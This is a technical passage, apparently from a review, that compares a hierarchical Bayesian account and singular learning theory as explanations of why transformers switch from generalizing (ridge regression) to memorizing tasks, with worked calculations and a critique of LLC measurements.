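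These ablations, however, compare the formula only with simpler versions of itself, not with an equally flexible rival. Since K_M is roughly a constant plus a multiple of D, a formula that used a simple function of D instead of the compressed size would probably fit about as well. The 20% of points used for testing also come from the same maps as the 80% used for fitting, and networks change gradually, so many test points are close to fitted ones. The results support the claims that the penalty rises with the number of stored tasks and that evidence accumulates ever more slowly, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the penalty is a program length.

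The explanation for the effect of network width depends on how one interprets the constants. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less. But the crossover point depends on the penalty divided by γ and the loss gap, so a wider network that learned stored tasks faster would also cross over sooner, even with the same penalty. The fit attributes the change to β because of how the boundary shifts across D, and no evidence outside the fit confirms this.

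Gibson and colleagues offer a more concrete reason why network size could matter. In a simplified network that could memorize Markov chains, they removed one hidden layer from the part that turns a summary of the context into a prediction. The number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile fell by a factor of ten. Removing the layer limits what the network can represent, whereas β describes a preference among predictors that the network could implement.

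### Predictions about timing

The formula predicts three things that you could not see by examining one finished network. First, at fixed D, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), so in ordinary training time the move towards memorizing should be quick at first and then slow down. The urn networks followed such curves closely, even at high D. However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each run and let its final level vary. The theory requires a final level of 1, but some runs trained at a constant learning rate levelled off below that.

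The formula also implies that behaviour should change fastest near the crossover, where small differences in N or D can determine which strategy is more probable. Wurgaft and colleagues found the strongest curvature close to the predicted boundary. However, they calculated the curvature from S-shaped curves they had already fitted, and such curves always bend most sharply on either side of their midpoint, so this test adds little to the first one.

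The prediction with the most content concerns the time to transience, the number of steps at which the relative distance reaches 0.5. Setting η to zero gives the earlier crossover formula with the estimated complexities filled in:

N*(D) = [log 2 × (K_M(D)^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

The outer exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies the effects of the larger penalty and the smaller loss gap at higher D. For example, suppose that α = β = 0.5 and that doubling D doubles K_M, halves the loss gap and leaves K_G too small to matter. The penalty is then multiplied by 1.41, the ratio in the brackets by 2.83, and N* by 8. The time to transience should therefore grow faster than D.

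Runs of 100,000 steps are too short to test this at higher D. Wurgaft and colleagues trained urn networks for that long up to D = 128, then extended training to 2 million steps at D = 256 and 10 million at D = 512, with a gradually falling learning rate. The observed times grew faster than D and matched the formula well at first, but at the last two points the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted. The general trend still held, but the formula becomes unreliable over the longest runs, which matter most for claims about what happens eventually.

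### How much of the delay comes from the data?

Because the constants are fitted to the network's behaviour, we cannot tell from the fit whether a late switch reflects a shortage of data or slow training. Cagnetta and Christensen make that distinction possible by deriving how much data each strategy needs on the same urns, without fitted constants or compressed code.

Let c be the number of colours, N the number of training sequences and T their length. Describing D urns takes D(c − 1) independent proportions. An ideal Bayesian learner that starts without knowing them has an average excess loss over the memorizing predictor of about

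D(c − 1) / (2NT) nats per draw,

once N is large. Added up over the whole training set, this gives a cost of ½ D(c − 1) log N, the same form as Schwarz's penalty with one parameter for each unknown proportion. The pseudo-count rule is close to a linear function of the colour counts, and such a function has only c² parameters, whatever the value of D. Its cost is therefore about c²/(2NT) per draw. For 512 urns of 8 colours, the comparison is between 3,584 parameters and 64.

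Complexity here means the number of quantities to estimate from the data. The Bayesian model predicts that the generalizing predictor appears at an amount of data that does not depend on D, the number of urns, and that the memorizing predictor takes over once the total number of draws, NT, exceeds roughly D × c, where c is the number of colours. The interval between these two points should grow linearly with D. The transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained made both transitions at the predicted scales. When they plotted the losses against NT/(Dc), the curves for different numbers of urns and colours fell on top of one another.

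Linear growth is compatible with the faster growth in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size of a fixed training set and searched for the best training procedure at each size, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues supplied new sequences at every step and counted training steps.

The second experiment has 512 urns of 8 colours, and each training step uses 64 sequences of 128 draws, so the network has seen 6,400 sequences after 100 steps. By the first formula, an ideal learner would then have an excess loss of about 0.002 nats per draw, so it would already know the urns well. Yet Wurgaft and colleagues allowed 10 million steps for the switch at this D. Nearly all of the delay must therefore come from how the network learns, and α, β and γ together have to account for it. In that sense, the penalty in the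 hierarchical model mostly summarises training, although it is expressed in the units of a prior.

### Where two hypotheses are too few

At N = 0 there is no evidence, so the formula uses only the prior, which gives the generalizing predictor most of the weight whenever it is much simpler than the other predictor. An untrained network does not behave this way, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the model only after the best possible mixture of the two predictors comes close to the network's outputs. They set the cut-off above the lowest error by 20% of the range between the lowest and highest error for urns and classification, and by 10% for regression, and they describe this choice as heuristic. The excluded period is short but includes the emergence of the generalizing predictor. The model explains why the network prefers that predictor once both are available, but not how either becomes available.

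The restriction to two predictors is harder to defend in richer settings. In the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues, a network can either generalize or memorize, and can do so by counting single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Early in training, nearly all their networks generalized from single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorized, first using single states and later pairs. With more chains, they switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extra predictors to be straightforward to add to their model, and the formula does extend easily to four sets of losses and complexities.

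The model would still not explain why networks with the same N and D can behave differently. Near the boundary of 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Some soon learned to generalize from pairs, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps. A posterior that depends only on N and D gives the same prediction for all 64. Gibson and colleagues attribute the split to a race between circuits inside the network.

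The measured time to transience, from when the network starts generalizing from pairs to when memorizing takes over, grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)², where D is the number of chains. If this pattern held, the interval at 6,000 chains would be 36 times as long as at 1,000, and from about 7,000 chains on the network would never memorize. By contrast, the hierarchical model gives a finite N* for every finite D, provided that there is some loss gap. Both curves bend upwards, so we can't distinguish them using runs that stop well short of the limit, and the figure of 7,000 is itself an extrapolation.

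### Does the network mix two predictors?

The formula uses the same weight w for every context. A fully Bayesian learner would adjust the weight for each context, because the context is also evidence about which predictor to trust. For example, the memorizing predictor needs 5.4 more bits than the generalizing predictor to encode the context with 9 reds in 30 draws, so this context favours the generalizing predictor by about 42 to 1. If training had left the odds even, a full update would give red a probability of about 0.31, while a fixed weight of one half gives 0.21.

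A fixed weight is a defensible description of what training has built into the parameters. But the two versions differ most on contexts from new tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks. They name extending it to new tasks as a next step.

Comparing outputs has a more general weakness because, according to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026), different beliefs about the task can lead to identical predictions. In the urn setting, the probability of the next colour depends only on the average of the possible proportions, weighted by how plausible they are. A network that is certain that the proportion of red is 50% and one that considers 10% and 90% equally likely both give red a probability of 0.5.

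Researchers can sample a network's implied belief about the urn by letting it continue a context by itself. They draw the next colour from the network's prediction, add it to the context and repeat this many times. The proportion of red in the completed sequence is one sample from that belief, and many continuations show the whole distribution. After a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples from a network trained on every possible proportion closely matched the correct posterior.

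Aswadi and colleagues then repeated the comparison between memorizing and generalizing for urns, linear regression and Markov chains. The networks' implied beliefs also showed the effect of task diversity and the temporary phase of generalization, so the pattern that the hierarchical model is meant to explain is not an artifact of comparing single predictions. The three-constant formula is still a claim about outputs.

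Turnbull and Simon more directly question the idea that two predictors compete. In their theory of kernel regression on the same regression tasks, the memorizing solution is a sum of terms of increasing polynomial degree, and the model learns the terms in that order. The sum of the terms up to degree three is already close to ridge regression. The model generalizes at first because it has learned only part of the memorizing solution, and it loses this ability as it learns the remaining terms.

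The two accounts imply different behaviour halfway through the switch. In a mixture with weight w, every term that separates the memorizing predictor from the generalizing one has reached the same fraction w of its final size, whereas in the kernel theory the lower-degree terms are nearly complete before the higher-degree terms begin to grow. A relative distance of 0.5 is compatible with both accounts because it combines all the terms into one number.

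Turnbull and Simon tested their theory on 12-layer transformers, using sets of 256 regression tasks. They gave the sets the same mean and spread in every direction, and changed mainly the fourth-order statistics of the weights, which describe how a distribution's tails differ from a bell curve's. When they reduced these statistics to 30% of their usual size, the networks generalized for longer before memorizing. When they removed them, the networks kept generalizing throughout training. Every set contains 256 tasks, so a memorizing predictor must store a table of about the same length for each set. In the hierarchical model, the delay would therefore have to come almost entirely from a smaller loss gap.

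## How does singular learning theory derive a complexity penalty?

The hierarchical Bayesian model starts from a chosen complexity measure, and the size of its penalty depends on an exponent fitted to the network's behaviour. Singular learning theory instead calculates a penalty from the loss function and how a network's parameters produce its predictions. This gives the term Δλ × log n in the earlier crossover argument.

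### Why counting parameters fails

Take a region U of the parameter space, such as the neighbourhood of a setting that implements ridge regression. Its marginal likelihood is

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n × L_n(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all settings w in U,

where L_n(w) is the average loss of w on the n training examples and φ is the prior density. The posterior probability of the region is Z(U) divided by the same integral over the whole parameter space. The free energy of the region is −log Z(U), so a low free energy means a high posterior probability. A region can have a low free energy because its best setting has a very low loss, or because a great many settings do almost as well as the best one.

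Schwarz's penalty of ½ log n per parameter assumes that the data determine every parameter to within a range proportional to 1/√n. But if a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a second weight b, its output depends only on the product ab. If the best product is 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 fits equally well, including a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5. More data narrow the range of plausible products but never distinguish between points on the curve. The penalty is therefore ½ log n, although the network has two parameters.

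In this case we could correct the formula by not counting the flat direction. But counting directions no longer gives the right answer if the best product is 0. The best settings then form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Each line has one flat direction away from the origin, but at the origin there are two, and the loss still rises when both weights move away from zero.

Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, so that a small step in any direction changes the predictions to first order. All other models are singular. Models with layers or hidden variables, including neural networks, are generally singular. The usual derivation of Schwarz's penalty also contains the logarithm of the determinant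 of the loss's Hessian. In a singular model this determinant can be zero, so its logarithm is undefined. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), earlier attempts to explain why training finds flat minima relied on this term anyway.

### The learning coefficient

The solution is to measure volume instead of counting parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) behaves like

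c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the multiplicity m is a whole number, and c is a constant. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly optimal even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting that meets the tolerance when an already small tolerance is halved.

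For example, if the excess loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With two parameters and an excess loss of x² + y², the settings with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

If the excess loss is (xy)², the good settings are those with |xy| below √ε. They form a cross along both axes. The cross covers a fraction √ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square where x and y run from −1 to 1. The power of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the extra logarithm gives m = 2. This is the loss of the two-weight network when the best product is 0, up to a constant factor.

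| Excess loss | Share of settings within 0.01 of the minimum | Share within 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 | 1 |
| x² + y² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| (xy)² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

The first two losses are both zero only at w = 0, but their coefficients differ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) likewise notes that λ depends on both the set of best settings and how quickly the loss rises around that set.

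*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives two rules for combining losses that depend on separate parameters. When the losses are added, their coefficients also add, so x² + y² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. When the losses are multiplied, the product has the smaller of the two coefficients, so x²y⁴ has λ = min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4.

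For more complicated losses, the general method is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers. For example, setting x = u and y = uv turns x² + y² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies small areas by |u|. If the loss contains a coordinate to the power 2k and the area factor contains it to the power h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest such value. In this example, u has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1 again. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes around each point. Watanabe applies this method to a neural network with three parameters and finds λ = 3/4, half of the 3/2 for a regular model of that size.

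Finding the coordinates is usually very hard. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient for polynomials, but it handles only two parameters. For networks of realistic size, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

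### Watanabe's free energy formula

The volume law leads almost directly to a penalty. Suppose that the prior is flat, m = 1 and V(ε) = cε^λ. Replace the training loss by its expected value, and write L* for the loss at the minimum. Adding up exp(−nε) over all the settings, grouped by their excess loss ε, gives

Z = exp(−n × L*) × c × Γ(λ + 1) × n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor n^(−λ) appears because a setting contributes much only if its excess loss is below roughly 1/n. More data make this tolerance stricter, and the volume within it shrinks. The free energy −log Z is then n × L* + λ log n plus a constant.

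Watanabe proved the general result for random data:

F = n × L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R,

where w* is a best setting in the region and R is a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back Schwarz's penalty. For a singular model, λ is at most d/2 as long as the prior density is positive at the best settings.

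The proof requires independent examples from a single distribution, a closed and bounded parameter region, a well-behaved prior, and log probabilities that are analytic functions of the parameters. On task mixtures, whole training sequences can serve as the independent examples. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version for reinforcement learning, in which the examples are independent but may come from different distributions. Requiring analytic functions is restrictive because some common network components are not analytic. The rectified linear unit, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives it a kink at zero.

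A further condition is that any setting with almost the same average loss as the best one must also have nearly the same loss on individual examples. This always holds if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, or if the model is regular at the best setting. Watanabe warns that it generally fails otherwise.

The explanation of transience depends on this difficult case, because the network is singular and no parameter setting close to ridge regression reproduces the true distribution, which is a mixture of D tasks. Lau and colleagues assume that the condition holds within each region, and they say it is unclear how reasonable this is for real data. If the condition fails, the free energy can grow differently, so the λ log n penalty for the ridge regression region is assumed rather than proven.

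### Which region holds the posterior?

Let U and V be two regions of the same network's parameter space. The best setting in U is simpler and the best setting in V has a lower loss. Subtracting their free energies gives the log posterior odds of V over U:

log odds = n × g − Δλ × log n + Δm × log log n + bounded terms.

The term g is the loss of U's best setting minus the loss of V's best setting, and Δλ and Δm are V's λ and m minus U's. The earlier crossover condition, log(n)/n = g/Δλ, comes from this formula without its last two terms.

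The same reasoning extends to any number of regions. The network's marginal likelihood is the sum of its regions' marginal likelihoods. Watanabe (2024) shows that, with K regions, the network's free energy is at most the lowest regional free energy and at least that value minus log K. One region therefore usually holds most of the posterior, and which region does so can change as n grows. This shift from one kind of solution to another within a single network is called internal model selection. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares it to a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing.

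*Patterning* (2026) explains that if two regions have the same loss, the coefficient λ determines which one dominates. The odds in favour of the simpler region grow as n^Δλ, where n is the amount of data and Δλ is the difference between the regions' coefficients. If Δλ is 1/4, 10,000 times as much data raises the odds tenfold.

A one-parameter example shows a complete switch. Let w range from −3 to 3 with a flat prior, and let the loss be the smaller of

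0.01 + w⁴ and 100 × (w − 2)².

The broad minimum at w = 0 has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 1/4, while the narrow minimum at w = 2 has a loss of 0 and λ = 1/2. The exponential integrals around them are about 1.81 × n^(−1/4) × exp(−0.01n) and 0.177 × n^(−1/2), respectively, so the odds of the broad minimum over the narrow one are 10.2 × n^(1/4) × exp(−0.01n).

| n | Posterior mass near the broad minimum | Posterior mass near the narrow minimum |
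|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| 200 | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 381 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The narrow minimum has the lower loss at every n, but it holds less of the posterior than the broad minimum until n reaches 381. The broad minimum's share rises slightly up to n = 25, because over that range the narrow minimum's extra complexity penalty grows faster than its advantage in fit.

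Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory in an 18-parameter network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input has a pair of weights, which you can draw as an arrow in a plane, and in many solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. The pentagon represents five inputs, with a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while the hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half.

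Given these values and the prior density at each solution, the formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior at different values of n, using ten data sets for each, and found the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the formula in a network where the coefficients can be calculated exactly. But the evidence concerns Bayesian inference, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network using small random batches of examples.

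The switch does not guarantee better predictions. Watanabe (2024) notes that the region with the lowest free energy may not be the one with the lowest error on new data, even when those data come from the training distribution.

### What geometry adds to a simplicity prior

In the one-parameter example, the simpler minimum had an advantage even though the prior was flat, because more of the nearby settings were almost as good as the best one.

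The derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues also starts from a share of parameter space, but it includes only the settings that implement a predictor exactly. In an analytic model, these settings usually have no volume, just as a curve has no area. Singular learning theory also includes settings that come close to the predictor, within a tolerance that shrinks as n grows. Fewer settings fall within the smaller tolerance, so the penalty λ log n increases with n, doubling between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000.

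The coefficient also depends on the architecture. Suppose the correct output is always zero. A one-layer network that computes w × input has an excess loss proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. With two layers that share the same weight, the output is w² × input, the loss is proportional to w⁴, and λ = 1/4. With three such layers, λ = 1/6. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that adding layers can also lower the exact coefficient in polynomial networks with repeated weights.

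The learning coefficient also depends on the correct output. If the correct output equals the input, the loss of the two-layer network near w = 1 is approximately proportional to (w − 1)², and λ is again 1/2. The coefficient therefore describes a solution in a particular network trained on particular data, and the same strategy may be simple in one architecture and complex in another. Carroll and colleagues could not assign a coefficient to ridge regression or the memorizing predictor apart from a network, so they had to measure trained transformers.

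Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, such as measuring a weight in different units. Measures based on the curvature of the loss often lack this property. Replacing a weight with its square can change λ, because the inverse, a square root, is not smooth at zero.

These results still require a choice of prior, since a prior that is flat in one set of coordinates is not flat in another. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior because it does not depend on the coordinates. In the shared-weight network with two layers, this prior is proportional to |w| and therefore zero at w = 0. That raises h from 0 to 1, so the coefficient becomes (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the regular value. Watanabe (2024) states more generally that λ is never below d/2 with the Jeffreys prior, so singular solutions lose their advantage. The geometric penalty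 therefore depends on choosing a prior with positive density at the singular settings, such as an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights.

Program length and the learning coefficient can also appear in the same formula. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits outputs a given data set. They construct a program that uses some of the bits to choose a parameter setting, with increasing precision, and other bits to generate data from it. For any computable model that meets certain conditions, the program gives each data set the model's marginal likelihood, to within a factor of about 5 however large n is. The resulting code length is at most

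n × L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms,

and the bounded terms include the length of the program that describes the model. A description of the model thus costs a fixed number of bits, while finding a good setting within it costs an amount that grows with log n. This result is only an upper bound, since another program might compress the data better.

### What the leading terms leave out

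The terms that researchers usually drop can substantially shift a crossover. In the one-parameter example, the equation 0.01n = ¼ log n puts the switch at about n = 120 instead of 381 because it omits the factor 10.2 in the odds, which reflects how steep the narrow minimum is. The logarithm of this factor is 2.3, which is larger than the ¼ log n penalty at any n below 10,000.

A prior has the same kind of effect. If its density were ten times higher at the narrow minimum than at the broad one, the switch would come at about n = 122, and if the ratio were reversed, it would come at about n = 624. In Chen and colleagues' network, leaving out the prior's contribution would lower the predicted switch from n = 601 to about n = 445.

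These constants matter less as n grows, but only gradually, because log n grows slowly. If the loss gap in the one-parameter example were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 50,300 examples, while the leading terms alone would give 25,400, which is still wrong by a factor of two. The log log n term is hard to distinguish from a constant in practice, since it rises only from 1.9 at a thousand examples to 2.6 at a million.

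Constants can also produce a switch from a complex solution to a simpler one with the same loss. Suppose the simpler region's coefficient is lower by 1/2, but its constant term puts it at a 148-to-1 disadvantage. The complex region dominates at first, and the simpler one overtakes it at n = e^10, or about 22,000 samples. Carroll and colleagues mention grokking as a possible example of such a switch, but nobody can predict its timing without knowing the constants.

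The coefficient λ describes the loss only very close to the minimum, so adding the constants does not fix every problem. Consider an excess loss of 0.0001w² + w⁴. The quadratic term dominates near zero, so λ = 1/2. But with a million examples, the posterior is still too wide for that term to matter much, and it behaves almost as it would for w⁴, with λ = 1/4. The actual penalty is 2.9 nats, whereas ½ log n gives 6.9. The quadratic term becomes important only at around 100 million examples.

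Chen and colleagues also caution against reading much into any agreement with the formula below about 400 examples, where they found it harder to assign posterior samples to particular polygons. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls Watanabe's theory inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite n. Until such results cover realistic networks, the formula predicts the direction of a switch at large n more reliably than the number of examples at which it happens.

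## Does measured complexity fit the switch from ridge regression to memorized tasks?

Singular learning theory predicts that a network will move to a new solution once that solution's lower loss outweighs its higher local learning coefficient (LLC). Testing this on the switch from ridge regression to memorized tasks requires estimating the LLC in trained transformers. Carroll and colleagues published such a test in January 2025.

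### The networks and their tasks

Each task is a list of eight weights drawn from a bell curve, and each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y) with noise of variance 0.125. Carroll and colleagues trained copies of a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They trained one copy at each of about two dozen values of task diversity D, from 1 to 32,768, and another that received a new task with every sequence (D = ∞). All copies started from the same parameter values and trained for 150,000 steps.

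Each larger task set contains all the tasks in the smaller ones, so the single task in the D = 1 set belongs to every set. This "root task" lets the researchers compare all the networks on sequences that could have appeared in each network's training.

The training loss averages the errors of all 16 predictions in a sequence, which matters because the two strategies differ mainly near the start. The memorizing predictor can usually identify a stored task after a few examples, while ridge regression needs about eight examples to determine eight weights. Their predictions are nearly the same by the end of the sequence.

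### Following behaviour through training

Carroll and colleagues used joint trajectory principal component analysis to see how the networks' behaviour changed without deciding in advance which strategies to look for. They gave every network the same 512 root-task sequences at about 2,200 times during training. With 16 predictions per sequence, each network produced 8,192 numbers each time, which they treated as the coordinates of a point. A training run is then a path through 8,192-dimensional space.

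Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points from all the runs vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the paths along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map of training. The researchers then marked the positions of ridge regression and of the memorizing predictor for each D. They had not used these reference points to choose the directions.

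The first direction roughly tracked progress in training, and the second separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors. With few tasks, the paths ran straight to the memorizing predictor. As D increased, they bent further towards ridge regression before turning back towards the memorizing predictor. With many tasks, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The map calls for some caution because its two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation, and the same analysis of a random walk also produces smooth curves with turning points. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it matches a separate measurement, the loss on new tasks.

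| Task diversity D | Loss on new tasks during training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | Memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway towards ridge regression, then rises | Memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards the level of ridge regression, then rises | Memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then partly rises | Between the two |
| 362 and above | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |

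The task diversity threshold is far below the 16,384 or more tasks that Raventós and colleagues found for their base model. Their transformer was deeper and narrower and their data were noisier, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

### What the loss and the LLC should look like

The earlier account of low, intermediate and high task diversity depends on two testable trends. The loss gap should shrink as D grows, and the LLC of the memorizing solution should start below that of ridge regression and pass it at about the D where a temporary ridge phase first appears. The first trend is almost mathematically certain because the two predictors converge, so the LLC trend is the main test of the account.

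### How to estimate an LLC

The estimate uses the volume law from singular learning theory. If the volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, and each setting is weighted by exp(−b × excess loss) for some positive number b, then the weighted average of the excess loss is λ/b. Multiplying this average by b gives λ. For example, if the excess loss is w² for a single parameter w, the average is 1/(2b), so λ = 1/2. This matches the volume law, because w² is below ε on an interval of length 2√ε.

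Nobody can calculate this average directly over millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a random batch of data and move a little downhill.
3. Move a little back towards w*, in proportion to the distance from it.
4. Add a small random number to every parameter.
5. Record the loss and return to step 2.

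In symbols, one round is

new w = w − (s/2) × [b × slope of the loss + γ × (w − w*)] + noise of variance s,

where s is the step size and γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The noise pushes the parameters away from w*, and the slope pushes them back wherever the loss rises steeply. In a broad, flat region they can wander far while the loss hardly rises. The pull makes it less likely that they drift into a different solution. The estimate is

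λ ≈ b × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Carroll and colleagues ran eight such chains of 4,000 steps from each trained network, discarded the first 2,500 steps and averaged the losses over the rest. They chose the step size from a range where changing it hardly affected the estimate.

They set b to 30. The theory recommends b = n/log n for n examples, which gives 30 for only about 150 sequences. Setting b to 30 also makes the measurement fairly coarse. An estimated LLC of 15 would mean that the sampled settings had an average loss 0.5 above the minimum, four times the noise variance. A solution can look simpler at this tolerance than at a finer one.

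Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply weight matrices. The exact coefficients are known for these networks, and the estimates matched them at sizes up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are available for transformers, so only comparisons between similar networks are meaningful. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter give more accurate estimates on deep linear networks. Carroll and colleagues used a sampler without this adaptation.

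### What the measurements showed

Both trends appeared. The loss gap shrank as D grew, and the trained networks had losses close to those of the predictors they resembled. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with D and passed the D = ∞ network's estimate around the start of the ridge phase. At high D, where the networks ended near ridge regression, the estimates settled at the D = ∞ level. Three smaller transformers showed the same qualitative pattern, with slightly lower task diversity thresholds.

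The result would have counted against the theory if the memorizing network had still had the lower LLC at D = 64, because the leading terms of the formula would then not have explained a ridge phase there.

However, the LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising above D = 32, which does not fit the explanation, because a network that stores 128 tasks has four times as much to store as one that stores 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have fully approximated the memorizing predictor.

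The plateau also makes the timing hard to explain. The loss on new tasks reached its lowest point after 3,180 steps at D = 32 and after 14,700 steps at D = 128, 4.6 times as many. If the difference in LLC is constant and evidence grows in proportion to training steps, the crossover condition would require the loss gap to be about a quarter as large at D = 128 as at D = 32. If evidence grew only as the square root of training steps, the gap would still have to halve.

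The gap between the ideal predictors shrinks much less than that. Identifying one of 128 tasks takes two more bits of information than identifying one of 32, and with so little noise a single early example supplies about three bits, so the memorizing predictor needs less than one extra example. By a rough calculation, its overall advantage falls by less than a quarter. Either the LLC estimates miss some of the added complexity above D = 32, or something other than the loss and the LLC delays the switch.

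### What stands in for the competing solutions

The theory compares two solutions at the same D, but Carroll and colleagues could measure only the one each network had at the end of training. Up to D = 128 that was the memorizing solution, and from D = 362 it was ridge regression. They used the D = ∞ network to represent ridge regression at every D. But the LLC also depends on the training distribution, so the same ridge regression parameters could have one LLC when every sequence brings a new task and another when there are only 64 tasks. At high D, no network memorized the tasks, so they could not measure the memorizing solution's LLC, which is predicted to be high.

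The sampling was also least reliable for some final checkpoints from low-D runs, which represent the memorizing solution. In a check of 25 checkpoints, the average loss differed between the early and late parts of the chains by less than 1% for 16 and by less than 2% for 22, but the exceptions included these final checkpoints. If the loss in their chains was still climbing, their estimates are too low.

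Measuring the LLC throughout a run avoids some of these problems, because the data stay the same while the network changes strategy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used this approach in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and called their evidence linking the LLC to stages of training suggestive. In a similar regression transformer trained with D = ∞, the LLC rose as the network began to use the context, then fell later in training while many internal weights collapsed towards zero.

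When Carroll and colleagues tracked their own networks in this way, the LLC of some networks at the lower end of the intermediate range of D jumped at about the time they turned away from ridge regression, as expected if they were moving to a more complex solution. At higher intermediate D, the jump was weaker or absent, possibly because LLC was declining across all the networks at around the same time, which would have hidden it. The within-run evidence therefore supports the explanation for only part of the range in which the ridge phase occurs.

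Carroll and colleagues also consider that the final parameters may be the wrong ones to measure. The network may first approach an early, rough version of ridge regression, and the LLC of that version would then determine when the network moves away from it. A network trained to the end with D = ∞ has gone through the later collapse of its weights, so its LLC could be quite different.

### What a test of the timing would need

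Carroll and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative. They do not put the measured losses and LLCs into the crossover formula to calculate when each network should switch. That calculation would require the loss and LLC of both solutions on the same training distribution. One could estimate the LLC of a checkpoint from the ridge phase at D = 64 on the 64-task data, although the estimate would be harder to interpret if the checkpoint was not at a minimum of the loss.

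A test would also need a rule for converting training steps into Bayesian examples. Counting every training sequence as one example predicts the switch too early. The LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, so the difference between two solutions is at most about 1.3 million. At D = 128, four examples in a sequence give ridge regression no information about four of the eight directions in which tasks vary, so its squared error is about 4 higher than that of the memorizing predictor. With a noise variance of 0.125, this single prediction adds 16 nats per sequence to the loss gap. Even with the largest possible difference in LLC, the leading terms put the crossover at about 1.2 million sequences, or 1,100 steps, whereas the network moved away from ridge regression at step 14,700.

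The leading terms are unreliable when there are fewer examples than parameters, so this calculation does not refute the theory, but it does mean that the conversion rule has to account for a large part of the delay. Researchers could fit the rule on a few values of D and then predict the switching times at others. If they needed a new rule for each D, the measured LLCs would not help explain the timing.

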